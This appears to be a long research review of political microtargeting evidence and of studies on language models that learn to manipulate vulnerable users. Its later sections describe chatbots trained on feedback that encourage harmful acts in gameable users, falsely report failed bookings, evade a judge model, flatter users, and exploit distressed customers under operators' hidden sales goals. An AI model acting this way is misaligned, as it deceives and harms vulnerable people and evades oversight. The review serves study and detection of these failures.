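A language model can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran an early test of this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, giving GPT-4 details of each participant's demographics and politics. Across four policy issues, messages tailored to their reader raised support by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for generic messages and 3.1 points for messages tailored to someone with different characteristics.

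Overall, the gap between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but tailored messages did significantly worse on two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Giving GPT-4 more details about a person didn't help. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest as one possible explanation that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of the person's group, which put off actual members.

Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough, and that simple demographics are a poor substitute for rich psychological data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the experiment didn't settle whether AI can personalize persuasion, but answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely have psychological profiles. They also pointed out that they had measured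 changes in attitude directly, unlike some of the research that Teeny and Matz cited. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of what campaigns could do in 2024, but a weaker one if the experiment is used to judge what a company could do with years of someone's private messages.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of using GPT-4 to change people's minds. About 1,860 Americans took part in a study on immigration and 1,820 in one on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and some read a message that GPT-4 had customized using their survey answers. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued with them or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. All four approaches shifted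 opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers had expected the generic message to do worst and the interview to do best.

That result conflicts less with the 70% advantage than it appears to. The studies could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. If a generic message moves opinion by 2.5 points, a 70% advantage would add 1.75 points, which they could easily have missed. Argyle and colleagues also found that the customized messages made much the same arguments as the generic ones but presented them differently. In the Tappin experiment, the model chose between separate adverts, some of which may have made quite different arguments.

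Larger experiments have also found that personalization matters less than other ways of making AI persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive and changing its instructions up to 27%, while personalization made much less difference.

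### Choosing which voters to contact

Selecting whom to target can work even when the same message is best for everyone and tailoring can't help, as long as that message moves some people more than others. Campaigns have a strong reason to look for the people it moves more, because the average voter hardly moves.

*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, by Kalla and Broockman, draws on 49 field experiments with real campaigns. In general elections between a Democrat and a Republican, their best estimate was that campaign contact had essentially no effect on which candidate people chose. Early contact sometimes persuaded people, but the effect had usually worn off by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

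Kalla and Broockman ran nine of these experiments with Working America, an organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation. Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those groups, which is in effect uplift modelling. Kalla and Broockman report that this targeting gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, compared with targeting by polls, experience and intuition. In another state's Senate race, it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations.

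Those numbers would be remarkable if they held up, but they are the best results from a mixed set. Of the four estimates, which cover the presidential and Senate races in the two states, only one was clearly above zero. All four come from comparing how contacted and uncontacted voters' opinions changed over time, because Working America did not randomly choose whom to contact at that stage.

In an experiment in North Carolina, Working America sent voters flyers attacking the Republican governor over the cost to the state of a law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, which the organisation hadn't foreseen. It then removed many white voters from its lists. On average, the flyers seemed to backfire with those voters, as the helpful call did with the phone customers who left after it.

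In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group found persuadable voters differently, by asking people about their views. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with the group to identify voters who supported abortion rights, then posted them a leaflet explaining that the Republican senator did not, which changed votes. The most persuadable people were those about to vote against their own views because they didn't know the senator's position. Their shift probably came almost entirely from a good reason rather than an exploited weakness. Kalla and Broockman note that few campaigns could repeat this, since it needs a senator who disagrees with many supporters and a way to identify those supporters individually.

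### How much do voters differ?

An advert's average effect could be small because it hardly moves anyone, or because it attracts some voters and repels others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tried to distinguish between these explanations in *The small effects of political advertising are small*. During 2016 they ran 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans, using 49 presidential campaign adverts. Participants watched one or two of these adverts, or a car insurance advert, and then answered questions about the candidates.

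The campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They also moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, though that change could have been chance. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for attack adverts and positive ones. If large groups of voters were highly persuadable, they didn't match any of these categories.

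This is good evidence against big differences between the parties, but weaker evidence against a big difference for independents. Coppock and colleagues estimate that adverts moved independents' voting intention by 0.9 points more than Republicans', with a standard error of 2 points. The true difference could therefore lie anywhere between about −3 and +5 points. A five-point difference would be seven times the average effect and very useful to a campaign. Because the experiments compared broad political groups, they also can't show whether effects vary with loneliness, anxiety or trust.

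A much larger experiment did find opposite effects in two groups of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, ran the adverts for eight months, mainly on social media, and withheld them from a random group of voters. Each person the platforms could match saw adverts an average of 754 times. On average, the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12.

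| Voters | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|
| All | −0.06 points |
| Leaning to Biden | +0.4 points |
| Leaning to Trump | −0.3 points |

The 0.7-point difference between Biden and Trump leaners is barely statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because adverts attacking Trump might encourage people who already dislike him to vote and discourage those who were planning to support him. Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't see whom anyone voted for, so they don't know whether the adverts changed people's minds or only their enthusiasm.

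A pro-Biden campaign gains as much when a Trump supporter stays at home as when an extra Biden supporter votes. If Acronym had trained an uplift model to raise turnout, the model would have put Trump leaners at the bottom of the list. If the goal had been to raise Biden's margin, the model could have kept them on the list because the adverts made them less likely to vote.

Acronym picked people with middling scores for Trump support and turnout, and later limited the campaign to those with low scores for political attention or for having a degree. It thought these people were persuadable, but no experiment had shown that they were.

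Even among Biden leaners, extra votes were expensive. The campaign spent about $2.70 for each voter it tried to reach. An effect of 0.4 points means one extra voter for every 250 Biden leaners, at a cost of about $670. Biden leaners had Trump support scores of 30 to 40. If we read those scores as percentages, around 35 of every 100 extra voters would have backed Trump and 65 Biden, for a net gain of 30 votes. Each net vote would then have cost over $2,000. This figure is rough and ignores any changes of mind, but it indicates how little the campaign got from adverts that people saw hundreds of times.

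### Adverts that tell people not to vote

Some campaigns try to keep people from voting. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recorded the Facebook adverts that about 13,500 Americans saw during the six weeks before the 2016 election. They found 59,771 voter-suppression adverts from groups that hadn't disclosed their campaigning to the authorities. Some called for an election boycott, some gave false information about voting, and others promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate the recipient was likely to support.

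Non-white voters in majority-minority counties of battleground states received the most of these adverts, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and party. One Russian-run advert, presented as the work of a Black American group, called for a boycott of the election. Its buyers tried to reach Black voters by selecting Facebook users with interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". The senders evidently chose people by race and place, and nothing in the data suggests that they had estimated who would respond most.

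Turnout was 65.9% among people who saw suppression adverts and 67.8% among those who did not, after the researchers weighted the groups to match on 35 characteristics. Among non-white voters in minority counties in battleground states, the gap was 17 points. If the adverts caused these gaps, they had a far larger effect than any advert in the randomized experiments.

There are reasons to doubt that the adverts lowered turnout. The study is observational, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see them. Kim and colleagues argue that users don't choose which adverts appear, which removes one source of bias. But advertisers and Facebook do choose, and they may have picked people who, for reasons the 35 characteristics missed, were already less likely to vote. The same problem inflated the apparent effect of ordinary adverts in the Facebook comparisons described earlier. Participants also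 saw fewer than five adverts on average, while Acronym's hundreds of adverts moved turnout by less than half a percentage point.

Kim and colleagues ran several checks, including a placebo test on turnout in 2012, and concluded that hidden differences were unlikely to explain the result. However, the gap was not significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political adverts, or only with people who had seen none. Their evidence about who received the adverts is therefore much stronger than their evidence about how many of those people did not vote.

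### Why the gains are usually modest

Selection can only exploit differences between people that a campaign can detect. Suppose effects vary across voters in a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ, and the campaign's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects. The average effect on the people it contacts is then

m + ρ · σ · i,

where i depends only on how choosy the campaign is. For the top 20% of scores, i is about 1.4.

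Suppose contact has an average effect of 0.5 percentage points, the effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across voters, and predicted effects have a correlation of 0.4 with true effects. Contacting only the 20% of voters with the highest scores then raises the average effect to about 1.1 points. This is roughly double the original effect, but the campaign still moves only about one in 90 of the people it contacts. If the standard deviation were 5 points and the correlation 0.7, the same calculation would give an average effect of 5.4 points.

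Party loyalty is probably the main reason both m and σ are small in general elections. Most people already know which party they support, and rival campaigns answer each other's adverts. Results from primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose, fit this explanation.

Campaigns also struggle to get a high ρ because they learn so little about each voter. The ballot is secret and public records show only who voted, so a campaign has to run a survey to find out whether it changed minds. Rand made a similar point to MIT News, saying that Facebook can learn who bought a product and keep improving its targeting, while reliable information about votes is much harder to get.

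In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 adverts on over 500,000 people through the platform Swayable. The average experiment had about four adverts and 3,400 people. That may be enough people to spot an especially good advert, but it is far too few to find out which voters respond best, by the earlier arithmetic on sample sizes. A platform that pooled results across campaigns could do better, provided that people who respond to one advert also respond to others.

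These limits come from elections as much as from the technique. A company selling products gets quick feedback, has customers whose choices rarely depend on party loyalty, and can repeat its experiments every week. The modest results in politics are therefore weak evidence that commercial targeting is harmless.

### What changes when the persuader is a chatbot

Most of these experiments used a single advert, a short message or one visit from a canvasser. Conversations with recent AI models can move people much further. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters at changing attitudes. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 points, while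 the AI moved them by nearly 13. The AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations to charity.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

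The open chatbot had by far the larger effect, perhaps partly because it could spend a whole conversation on the subject while the covert one had to wait for it to come up. Even so, the result counts against the idea that hidden influence is the most powerful kind, because the more effective chatbot argued openly and gave people reasons they could inspect.

Larger average effects also leave more room for people to differ. An advert that moves voters by 0.7 points on average can't move many of them a lot unless it moves others in the opposite direction. A conversation that moves people by 13 points on average might move everyone by about that much, or it might move a quarter of them by 50 points and the rest hardly at all. An operator would gain much more from choosing whom to target in the second case. We can't infer much about which case applies to chatbots from the finding that adverts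 affect most voters about equally.

### Were the voters who moved the vulnerable ones?

These studies can't show whether targeting singles out the most manipulable people, because none measured how vulnerable people were and then checked whether the most vulnerable were persuaded most. They recorded party, age, race and education, and in one case a personality trait, but not distress, loneliness or confusion.

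The closest evidence comes from comparisons between broad groups. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but found no significant difference by education, gender, party, religion or political engagement. Some older people are easier to deceive, but most 46-year-olds are not in cognitive decline. The age difference could also be due to chance, because even if none of the six traits mattered, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. In Acronym's experiment, differences by age, race and gender were small and not significant.

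A lack of information can make people responsive for good reasons or bad ones. This applies to the people Acronym concentrated on, who paid little attention to politics, though targeting them may look more troubling because less-educated households also got the credit-card offers with the worst hidden charges. The Oregon voters changed their minds because a leaflet told them something true about their senator. Another campaign in 2016, posing as Hillary Clinton's, told people to avoid the queue and "vote from home", and a court later convicted the man behind it. Anyone who believed him also lacked information, and he exploited that. An uplift model would label both groups persuadable if it counted success as getting the response each sender wanted.

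Political targeting may leave out some of the most vulnerable people. Acronym excluded anyone with a turnout score below 20, since there is little point in persuading someone who won't vote. People in a serious crisis may be less likely to vote, and therefore less likely to be targeted, just as shops don't target people who have no money left to spend. This doesn't protect them when the sender's aim is to discourage people from voting.

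A better test would measure vulnerability before the experiment and ask people afterwards how the persuader had influenced them. The charity contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did something like the second part by having donors and non-donors rate their conversation partner on 14 items. These covered information about the cause and its impact, as well as tactics such as stirring up emotion and making people anticipate regret. If vulnerable people gave more only when the persuader relied on regret, that would be evidence of exploitation, but if they gave more after hearing what the charity does, they might simply have been generous.

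## Language models that target vulnerable users

A shop that targets customers by estimated treatment effect keeps a control group, fits a model and ranks its customers. Even if a chatbot company does none of this, training the chatbot to get good ratings can lead it to choose replies by their treatment effects, including effects that exist only because a user is vulnerable.

### Targeting by effect without estimating one

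Suppose a chatbot can answer a person with characteristics x in several ways. Write a for the reply it gives, a₀ for a neutral reply, and Y for the rating the person gives afterwards. The reply with the highest expected rating is also the reply with the largest effect compared with the neutral one:

argmaxₐ E[Y | x, a] = argmaxₐ { E[Y | x, a] − E[Y | x, a₀] }.

Argmax means the choice of a that makes the expression largest. The term subtracted on the right is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change which a makes the expression largest.

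Take two invented users who both say they are tempted to start gambling again, with ratings out of 10.

| | Neutral reply | Encouragement | Honest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent user | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent user | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A chatbot that always gives the reply with the highest expected rating will encourage the dependent user and warn the independent one. These replies also have the largest effect available for each person, +4 for the dependent user and +2 for the independent one, even though nobody calculated the effects.

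In the story of Ruth and Omar, going by buying rates led the shop to the wrong customer because it was comparing different people, who start from different baselines. A system that compares two replies to the same person avoids this mistake, since the baseline is the same for both. The shop also had to estimate each customer's effect explicitly because it had a limited number of vouchers to share out. A chatbot answers everyone who writes to it, so it doesn't need to rank its users.

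The argument requires the chatbot to try different replies on similar people. Language models do this by default, because they choose words partly at random, so two users with the same problem get different answers. If training then makes the answers that earned good ratings more likely, the process works like a continuous experiment.

The chatbot also needs some information about who it is talking to. Let q be the probability, given what the chatbot can see, that a user would reward encouragement. Compared with a warning, encouragement gains g rating points from such a user and loses l points from anyone else. It pays when

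q · g > (1 − q) · l, or equivalently q > l/(g + l).

The best policy can treat even a very small group differently if its members are easy enough to distinguish from other users. In the table, g is 5 and l is 6, so the threshold is about 55%. If 2% of users are dependent and nothing distinguishes them, q is 2% for everybody and the best policy is to warn every user. But suppose 80% of dependent users mention that they have nobody else to turn to, and only 1% of other users do. Then about 62% of the people who mention it are dependent, and the best policy is to encourage everyone who mentions it.

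### A chatbot that learned to find gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces this pattern. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their settings. It talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users might. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

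In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model praised the plan as clever. In another setting, a booking tool kept failing without users seeing it, and the model learned to tell them that their bookings had gone through.

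Most people wouldn't rate a therapist highly for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each user came with a background note like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while answering the rest appropriately. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were smaller.

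Because the word "gullible" could have made the task too easy, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible. The researchers suggest that a description like "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. Training can evidently produce this targeting without any concept of vulnerability, using any trait that goes along with rewarding bad advice.

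Two further versions removed the notes. When the opening message gave only a faint hint of the user's type, the model struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but did so easily in two. When the openings were identical, the only cue was how each user responded during the conversation. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. At those rates, with equal numbers of each, about a fifth of the harmful conversations were with users who weren't gameable.

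A chatbot can collect users' characteristics during the conversation, partly from their reactions to what it has just said, whereas a shop has to know these about its customers before it sends an email.

### Safeguards that sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations much. But they did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was getting better.

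The tests were weak detectors. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training was gameable, and when 2% were, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test is unlikely to reveal the behaviour if it leaves out the trait that triggers it, and averaging over all users dilutes any signs that do appear.

Another safeguard used a separate model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This protected its rating just as well and was harder for the judge to detect. In the therapy setting, the judge could detect most harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline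 conversations that the judge let through.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it sometimes described deceiving the user for that purpose. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. It still matters for the dispute over whether manipulation requires an intention, because the behaviour exploits people even though the written reasoning seldom contains an intention to exploit them.

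### How much the experiment proves

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies and planted the cues. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and use such a group if one exists, but not whether real users form one or how large it would be. Llama-3-8B is also small and old by current standards, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

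A later experiment changed what the model could see. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from zero to half. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

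Before training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with either group. Asking for honesty made little difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

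When users' goals were hidden, the model flattered everybody. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result looked much more like what Williams and colleagues had found. The model endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals 5 to 33 percentage points less often than before training, depending on the run and on which judge labelled the replies.

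The threshold formula helps explain the difference. When goals were hidden, a user's opening message identified the goal with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so q was similar for everyone. The model also rarely challenged users during training, so it got little feedback on who would have preferred that. With better information about users, the fault therefore affected mainly the people who would welcome it, rather than everyone.

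The two experiments had different results with arbitrary cues. Zhang and colleagues gave one model a meaningless tag for each type of user, and it didn't learn to target by the tag, whereas Williams and colleagues' model quickly learned to target by favourite colour. Zhang and colleagues report that training had gone differently in that single run, so we don't yet know how reliably models exploit arbitrary cues.

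### Do real users reward bad replies?

Companies do train on real feedback. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It also said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage highlighted by the blogger Willison (2025). An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

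This is good evidence that approval from real people can help push a widely used model towards flattery, but it doesn't show targeting, which would require a comparison between different kinds of user. The episode also exposes a weakness in how companies check new models. OpenAI tests them on a small number of users and looks at aggregate figures such as ratings and usage. If a model learned to give a vulnerable minority bad advice that they liked, those figures would go up.

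Evidence from human preference data is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
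|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers on a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it concerned claims that deserved agreement. The middle row is more worrying because those raters are the closest to ordinary users. When someone on Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about right and wrong or about a relationship, the more agreeable reply won far more often than it lost. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a stronger preference for agreement in conversations where the user seemed unreceptive to being contradicted. Users therefore differ in how much they reward agreement, and the difference is detectable in what they write, which a learner would need to target them.

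People also seem to like sycophantic replies for reasons that could make their feedback misleading. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. After discussing a real past conflict with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they had been right, less willing to repair the relationship and more trusting of the AI. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed pairs of manipulative and neutral replies to 34 people. Participants readily noticed blatant tactics but often took flattery for ordinary chatbot politeness. A few preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining, and such users might well give it a thumbs-up.

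It is uncertain how many real users are vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai and found markers of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. That is a sixth of the smallest share that Williams and colleagues tested, though it counts conversations rather than people, and someone can be gullible without being severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, *Who's in Charge?* estimates that some 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. Those conversations would give a learner plenty of examples, even though their share looks negligible in an average.

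Memory features give a chatbot more information about its users. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, so tailoring the reply to the user can explain only part of the increase. The users were synthetic, and the average doesn't show whether agreement rose most for the users it would hurt most.

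Williams and colleagues also note, as circumstantial evidence, that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something seriously harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but companion apps may attract more lonely or distressed people than other chatbots, so the training may not be the cause.

### When a business supplies the goal

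In the cases so far, the chatbot acquired the aim that led to targeting during training, and nobody asked for it. A chatbot can also be given an aim directly. Many companies' websites have assistants built on someone else's language model. The operator, the business that deploys the assistant, writes hidden instructions for it, which may include selling a particular product. Such an assistant can target vulnerable customers without having learned from their responses.

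Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how often this happens with 15 language models. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in areas such as travel, insurance and health. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend and kept the decisions on which it had a clear preference. They then instructed it to promote the *other* option. If the model then steered customers toward that option, the instruction was very likely the cause.

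Every customer also disclosed something about themselves. Each vulnerable message had a control that differed in one sentence. Across the four kinds of pair, that sentence showed whether the customer was anxious or calm, whether they had little money or plenty, how much they knew about the subject, or whether they had anyone to talk it over with. Two language models labelled all 619,600 replies. They labelled a reply as exploitative if it used the disclosed situation as a reason to take the promoted option, to decide at once or to stop asking others. Expressing sympathy or explaining what something cost didn't count as exploitative.

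The measure of targeting is a difference between two differences. Write e for the share of replies that exploit the disclosure. Then

targeting = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customers) − (e with goal − e without goal, control customers).

If a sales goal raised exploitation by 15 points for customers short of money and by 5 points for customers with plenty, targeting would be the difference, 10 points. That difference is an effect of the customer's disclosure on the assistant, not τ(x), the effect of a message on the customer.

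The nine open models in the study steered customers towards the promoted option in 54% of replies when they had a plainly stated goal, compared with 14% when they had no goal. Their targeting depended on the disclosure and the kind of instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Distress | Financial strain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated plainly | +6.7 points | +10.4 points |
| Goal with a reward for success | +11.6 points | +15.8 points |
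| Goal to be kept hidden from the customer | +0.4 points (could be chance) | +10.2 points |

Having nobody to ask made no difference to how much exploitation customers met. Customers who said they knew little about the subject met less exploitation than those who claimed to know a lot, by 3.4 points when the goal was stated plainly. This may be because the label also covers replies that use a customer's strengths, such as flattering a knowledgeable customer into a purchase. The control customers matter because the label includes these replies.

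The assistants' tactics varied with what customers disclosed. They mostly offered distressed customers emotional relief, and told customers short of money that the expense was really a saving or an investment. With customers who had no one to talk to, they often presented themselves as someone to rely on.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' disclosed distress or financial strain to promote it. GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that did not follow the goal, promoting the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under every instruction. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31% of replies when the goal was plain, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. The newest Gemini model in the study had targeting scores of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain, far above the average for the open models.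 Newer and more capable models are therefore not reliably better or worse, which suggests that developers' choices account for much of the difference between them.

The plainly stated goal contained nothing about exploiting anyone. Models may have picked up the habit from human sales writing, which often ties a product to whatever the customer has just mentioned, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. An operator who gives an assistant an ordinary sales target could therefore get replies that pressure people in financial trouble, without asking for such replies or knowing about them.

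The exact figures deserve some caution. All the decisions were invented, written in English, and settled in one reply. The promoted option was always the one the model had not recommended, so the results don't cover a business promoting a product that suits the customer. The two labelling models agreed well on whether a reply steered the customer but only moderately on whether it was exploitative, and agreement between two human annotators showed a similar gap.

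### Catching it from the outside

A regulator or consumer group would usually see the conversation but not the operator's instructions, so Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers that work without those instructions. Among replies that steered the customer, the classifiers distinguished exploitation from ordinary salesmanship with about 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when they also had the customer's message. General-purpose chatbots given the same task reached at most 62%.

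Those figures come from test sets with equal numbers of each kind. If one steering reply in ten were exploitative and the classifier were right 79% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 79 out of 1,000 such replies and wrongly flag 189, so only about three flags in ten would be right. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but not for penalising anyone. The classifiers also missed more exploitation when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because pressure and sympathy are expressed in many of the same words. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

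Establishing who is responsible is even harder. When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, classifiers trained on openly pursued goals did little better than guessing whether a push came from the operator or from the model's own tendencies. Training on examples of concealment helped considerably. The exploitation itself remained about as easy to detect as before.

### What happens to the people

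Jiang and colleagues had no real customers, so we can't learn from their data whether exploitative replies work. Two experiments with human participants provide more direct evidence, and in both the researchers set the AI's goal.

Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI advisers. The first was neutral and worked for the user's benefit. The second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option, and the third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. On financial decisions, the odds of rating that option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the second adviser as with the neutral one, and 8.0 times as high with the third. On emotional decisions, the odds were 5.5 times as high with the second and 5.7 times as high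 with the third.

Odds ratios sound larger than the changes in probability they describe. If 20% of people would favour the worse option after talking to the neutral adviser, ratios of 5.2 and 8.0 imply increases to about 57% and 67%. These effects would still be very large, though the decisions were hypothetical and little was at stake. The psychological tactics brought no clear overall advantage, which fits the results from the 15 models, where a goal alone was usually enough.

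In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a more realistic choice by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one e-book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
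|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

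Chatting made little difference unless the chatbot was meant to persuade. Participants chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time when the chatbot only listed them first, and 61.2% of the time when it tried to persuade them. By the bounds on response types given earlier, between 34% and 61% of participants would pick a sponsored book with persuasion but not without it. These were ordinary readers choosing an ordinary product, so a system this persuasive doesn't have to find unusually vulnerable people to change many choices.

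The labels may have reduced the share of participants choosing sponsored books by more than the measured 5.7 points. That drop was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of around 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with a separate group of people. Even a 12-point drop would leave nearly half of participants choosing sponsored books, and many participants failed to name the promoted books correctly despite the labels.

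It is debatable whether this was manipulation. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others did. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but the test is weak because around two-thirds of participants took the dollar however they had chosen their book. When the researchers then revealed what had happened, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

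In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and tied them to the reader's tastes, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were attaching warnings to the other books and describing them in a few flat words. Outright false claims were rare. A reader could check every sentence and still get a distorted picture, because the chatbots applied caveats selectively. These associations may not be causal, since the chatbots chose their own tactics and some readers may have been easier to persuade whatever the chatbot wrote.

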